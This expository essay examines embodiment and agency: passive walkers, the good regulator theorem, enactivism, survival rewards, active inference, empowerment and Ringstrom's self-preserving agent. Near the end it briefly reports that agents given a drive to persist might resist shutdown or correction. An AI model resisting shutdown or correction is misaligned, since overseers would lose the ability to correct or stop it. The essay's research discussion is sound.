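Good behaviour sometimes comes only partly from a program, and some machines behave well without one. Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer studied and built passive dynamic walkers, two-legged frames that walk down a gentle slope without a motor, a sensor or a computer. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, and gravity replaces the energy the walker loses when a foot hits the ground. With suitable leg lengths, weights and curved feet, a small error in one step becomes smaller in the next.

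Roboticists use the term "morphological computation" when the shape and materials of a body do work that a controller would otherwise have to do. A stiff-legged robot might need a program that corrects its joint angles many times a second. A robot with the right legs may walk just as well with a much simpler program. The term is loose, since the legs don't calculate anything in the ordinary sense.

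The walker is hard to reconcile with the idea that a body is a means. A means normally has a user, and nothing in the walker uses its legs. A defender of the idea can answer that the engineer is the user. A utility function over walks ranks possible frames, the engineer builds the best one, and the frame serves the engineer's goal. This works for McGeer's machines, but the utility function then describes the designer instead of the walker, as it did with the patterns in Orseau and Ring's Game of Life.

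Another answer is that the body contains more of a decision-maker than it seems to. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system within desired limits. If the title were true, a body that regulates well would have to contain a model, even if no one could point to it. Researchers in artificial life have since built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the original theorem covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex, and they prove a different theorem.

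The model consists of an agent with internal states x and an environment with states y. At each step, the agent's state determines its action, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer chooses a "good set" G of pairs (x, y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R such that a system that starts in R stays there forever.

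For example, suppose a thermostat with one bit of memory switches a heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19. The room warms by one degree at each step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. G contains every pair in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees, and R contains the four pairs that the system cycles through: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20.

The observer can now give the thermostat "beliefs" by listing the environment states that R pairs with each internal state:

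ψ(x) = all y for which (x, y) is in R

When the thermostat is on, ψ assigns it the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, 20 or 21. These beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who knows that the heater is on and the room is at 19 or 20 can expect 20 or 21 next. If the sensor then reads 21, they know the exact temperature. The thermostat switches off, and ψ assigns it only the belief that the room is at 20 or 21. That belief is true but leaves out some of the information, and Virgo and colleagues allow such forgetting.

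They prove that, in systems without randomness that change in discrete steps, an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it in this way, with beliefs that stay consistent and always imply that its goal is met. The beliefs are about the environment even when the good set concerns only the agent's internal states, such as an animal's body temperature, so a system that regulates only itself can be said to have a model of its surroundings.

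A model that attributes beliefs to a physical system may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief an observer attributes to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They place many simple robots between the two, because the robots' behaviour depends partly on their own responses and partly on how their bodies and surroundings happen to move. A passive walker is probably closer to the doorstop, although the swing of its legs does respond to the slope.

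The good set G is much like a utility function over world histories. It covers the agent's body as well as everything else, and could be written as a function that gives 1 to histories that stay inside G and 0 to the rest. But the definition of regulation treats agent and environment symmetrically apart from a convention about timing, so the thermostat and the room could again swap roles. Virgo and colleagues therefore list three separate choices for the observer: which system to call the agent and where it ends, what the agent is trying to do, and how it manages to do it. Choosing G settles only what the agent is trying to do.

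They suggest that someone who wants to remove the observer could study every possible division or score the divisions numerically. Another option, from biology, is to define the good set as all the states in which the system still exists.

### Organisms that maintain themselves

Unlike a robot, a cell produces its own body. The cell's chemistry makes its membrane, and the membrane keeps together the chemicals that this chemistry needs. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. The robot's casing was made in a factory, and shelving boxes does not renew it.

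Enactivism, an approach in cognitive science, builds on this idea. Enactivists hold that things have meaning for an organism because it has to maintain itself. Sugar is good for a bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without energy. This reverses the order in the utility-only view, where the goal comes first and gives the agent a reason to survive.

Autopoiesis alone doesn't explain why less sugar should be worse for a bacterium that has enough to live on, since its self-production either continues or stops. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that an organism also needs adaptivity, the capacity to detect that it is approaching the limits of survival and act before crossing them. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, initiate activity as well as react, and regulate that activity by its own norms.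 A swimming bacterium plausibly meets all three conditions, but a thermostat doesn't meet the third because whoever sets the dial chooses its target temperature.

On this account, something must maintain a boundary before it can be an agent, so a theory that starts with a utility function skips an earlier step. *Re-biologizing RL* (2025) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. It claims that evolutionary theory is not enough to define an agent, and that any theory of agency must be grounded in the thermodynamics of how life began.

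### Survival written as a utility function

The obvious reply is to put survival into the utility function. If a bacterium seeks sugar to live, the function assigns higher values to histories in which it lives longer, and finding sugar becomes a means to that end. *On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) shows how far ordinary reinforcement learning can handle this. It proposes a reward at each step equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent will be alive at the next step.

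The logarithm is there because the chances of surviving successive steps multiply, while rewards add. Suppose one plan gives an animal a 0.7 chance of surviving each of two days, and another gives 0.99 and then 0.45. The probabilities add up to 1.4 and 1.44, so the second plan scores higher. But the chance of surviving both days is 0.49 under the first plan and about 0.45 under the second. The logarithms add up to −0.71 and −0.81, so the first plan correctly scores higher.

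The conversion isn't exact when a plan can lead to different situations. Suppose one plan is equally likely to give a 0.9 or a 0.1 probability of survival, and another always gives 0.4. The first plan is better for survival, with an overall probability of 0.5. But its average logarithm is −1.20, against −0.92 for the second, so the worse plan gets the higher reward. Yoshida describes the learner's objective as a lower bound on the true one, which is consistent with such cases.

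In Yoshida's experiment, the agent moved around a grid of nine squares. Its battery lost 1 per cent at each step and gained 5 when the agent ate one kind of object. Eating the other kind halved the agent's chance of surviving the step. A battery level of 60 was the safest, and at 100 the chance of surviving a single step was about 0.2. The agent had to learn which object was food, and Yoshida reports that it learned to survive.

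Survival can be a goal like any other, but someone has to state which conditions count as being alive. Yoshida's model does this with an "alive" signal that depends on variables such as energy and water. It also puts the learning program inside a body, which stands between the program and the world. An enactivist could add that a function that scores a bacterium's life has to distinguish the bacterium from its surroundings. The boundary between agent and environment then moves from the description of the agent into its goal.

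Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, builds persistence in at another point. It describes an organism, usually bounded by a Markov blanket, as having a model that gives probabilities to its future observations. The organism acts so that its observations match the model. The mismatch for a single observation o is its surprise:

surprise(o) = −log₂ P(o)

Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.9 to feeling its normal temperature and 0.01 to feeling dangerously cold. The surprises are 0.15 and 6.64 bits. If staying outside carries a 50 per cent chance of dangerous cold, and the only alternative is a normal temperature, the expected surprise is 3.4 bits. A shelter that reduces the chance to 5 per cent also reduces the expected surprise to 0.48, so the animal takes shelter. (The full theory also gives weight to how much the animal can learn.)

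In this calculation, the same probability represents both what the animal expects and what it prefers. The animal needs no separate drive to survive, because its model already assigns high probability to the observations of a living animal. A defender of the utility-only view can reply that log P(o) is simply a utility, which is true in this simplified case. The formula also doesn't guarantee survival, since an animal whose model gave a probability of 0.9 to dangerous cold would stay outside. Survival depends on the probabilities in the model, which supporters of the theory justify by pointing out that an organism that exists must spend most of its time in states that allow it to exist.

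Virgo and colleagues see a resemblance between their belief map and one in some versions of Friston's theory, but they do not know whether the two are related in any precise way.

### Two conditions of embodiment

In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose giving artificial agents some features of organisms. They define embodiment by two conditions, named after terms from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment's state, so events in the environment can change them. "Being-towards-death" means that unless the agent works to prevent it, it drifts towards terminal states, which it can never leave.

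Most simulated agents meet these conditions only in part. Experience changes their policies, but nothing in the simulation can wear out their sensors or take away an action they can perform. When an agent "dies", the program usually resets it to the start. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulations in which damage blurs the sensors, motors weaken, and parts of the memory disappear at random.

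Their argument depends on empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. In a world without chance, an agent that fully observes the results has empowerment equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states it can bring about within a given time. If the warehouse robot can reach any of eight places in the next minute, its empowerment is 3 bits. With a damaged wheel, it might reach only two places, so its empowerment would be 1 bit. After a box has crushed its computer, only one outcome is possible, so its empowerment is 0.

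The definitions directly imply that terminal states have zero empowerment, so an agent that seeks empowerment has a reason to avoid them even if its goal doesn't mention death. Christov-Moore and colleagues also claim that an agent driven to persist will seek empowerment, because control over its surroundings helps it cope with threats it cannot foresee. This is plausible over long periods in a changing world, but it doesn't follow from the two conditions. A robot bolted inside a steel cabinet with a reliable power supply could last for decades while influencing almost nothing.

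They then argue for the two benefits in their title. To keep its options open in unfamiliar conditions, an agent needs causal models that still work in those conditions, and having them should help it generalise. Other agents can also widen or narrow its options, so protecting those agents should often benefit it. Where the agent's control over itself is imperfect, they think it may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself. They offer no theorem or experiment of their own for these claims, and they write in the abstract that empowering others "can" expand the boundaries of the self.

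The supporting evidence comes from other researchers' simulations, some of which use agents that maximise the variety of their future actions and states. These agents go straight to food when their energy is low and wander otherwise. When such an agent shares a world with a "pet" and its representation includes the pet's states, it gives up some of its freedom to let the pet move about.

Another simulation gives less support to the argument about care. Two agents both had to maintain themselves to survive. An agent helped its partner only when its own drive included the partner's departures from a healthy state; being able to observe the partner's condition was not enough. Since both agents were already vulnerable and mortal in the relevant sense, the care came from a term that the designers had added. This suggests that embodiment may make care possible to learn or easy to specify without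 ensuring that an agent will care for anyone.

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They think powerful agents with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, and they expect mortal agents to avoid gambles that cannot be undone. The drive would still conflict with some tasks. For example, adding a reward for survival lowered the delivery robot's expected deliveries.

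### An agent without rewards

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) gives a detailed design for an agent that preserves itself without rewards. The Self-Preserving Agent has internal conditions such as hydration, and neglecting them traps it in a death state. It compares goals by their "valence", the change in empowerment each would bring, and picks the sequence of goals with the largest gain. It drinks because dehydration would leave it unable to do anything else.

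A later paper develops the planning method. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, replace the usual total of expected rewards with the probability of reaching a goal without breaking a constraint:

κ(x) = the largest value, over all actions a, of g × c + (1 − g) × c × Σ P(x′ given x and a) × κ(x′), summed over all next states x′

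Here g is the probability that action a in state x achieves the goal, and c is the probability that it breaks no constraint. The sum covers the case where the agent must carry on. If several actions are equally likely to succeed, the agent takes the quickest.

Ringstrom and Schrater give the example of a honey badger that must bring honey and flowers to a friend without dying. Suppose the direct route takes two moves, with a 0.8 chance of surviving thirst on each, and the route past a lake takes three, with a 0.95 chance on each. The direct route succeeds with probability 0.64 and the lake route with probability 0.86, so the badger takes the lake route. Ringstrom and Schrater prefer such probabilities because they show what the agent is likely to bring about, which a total of rewards does not, and because the agent can reuse them when its goals change.

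In a forum discussion of Ringstrom's earlier paper, also titled *Reward is not Necessary*, participants debate whether the design counts against expected utility. One objects that rewards and utilities differ, so an agent could do without rewards and still maximise expected utility. The reply is that no quantity summed over a lifetime can represent an agent that always seeks more empowerment.

The objection is right about the planning method. The probability of an event equals the expected value of a function that gives 1 to histories where the event happens and 0 to all others, so κ is an expected utility over histories. A utility function over histories also doesn't have to be a sum of rewards. In Ringstrom's example, a video game character can carry at most 999 coins, but a reward for each coin would keep adding up. A function over whole histories can assign no extra utility to coins beyond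 999.

Choosing goals by empowerment is a harder case. Gains in empowerment along a path add up to the final level minus the starting level. An agent whose empowerment rises from 1 bit to 3 and then falls to 2 therefore has the same total gain as one whose empowerment stays at 1 and then rises to 2, although the first agent had more freedom on the way. A utility function could distinguish the two by scoring the average level, but calculating that average would still require the level at each moment.

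Suppose the warehouse robot stands still all night in a room with one door. Its empowerment is higher if the door is unlocked, because it could have left. A complete world history records the position of the bolt, so a utility function can assign different numbers to the locked and unlocked cases. To work out those numbers from the bolt's position, someone must know that the robot can move its wheels but not the bolt.
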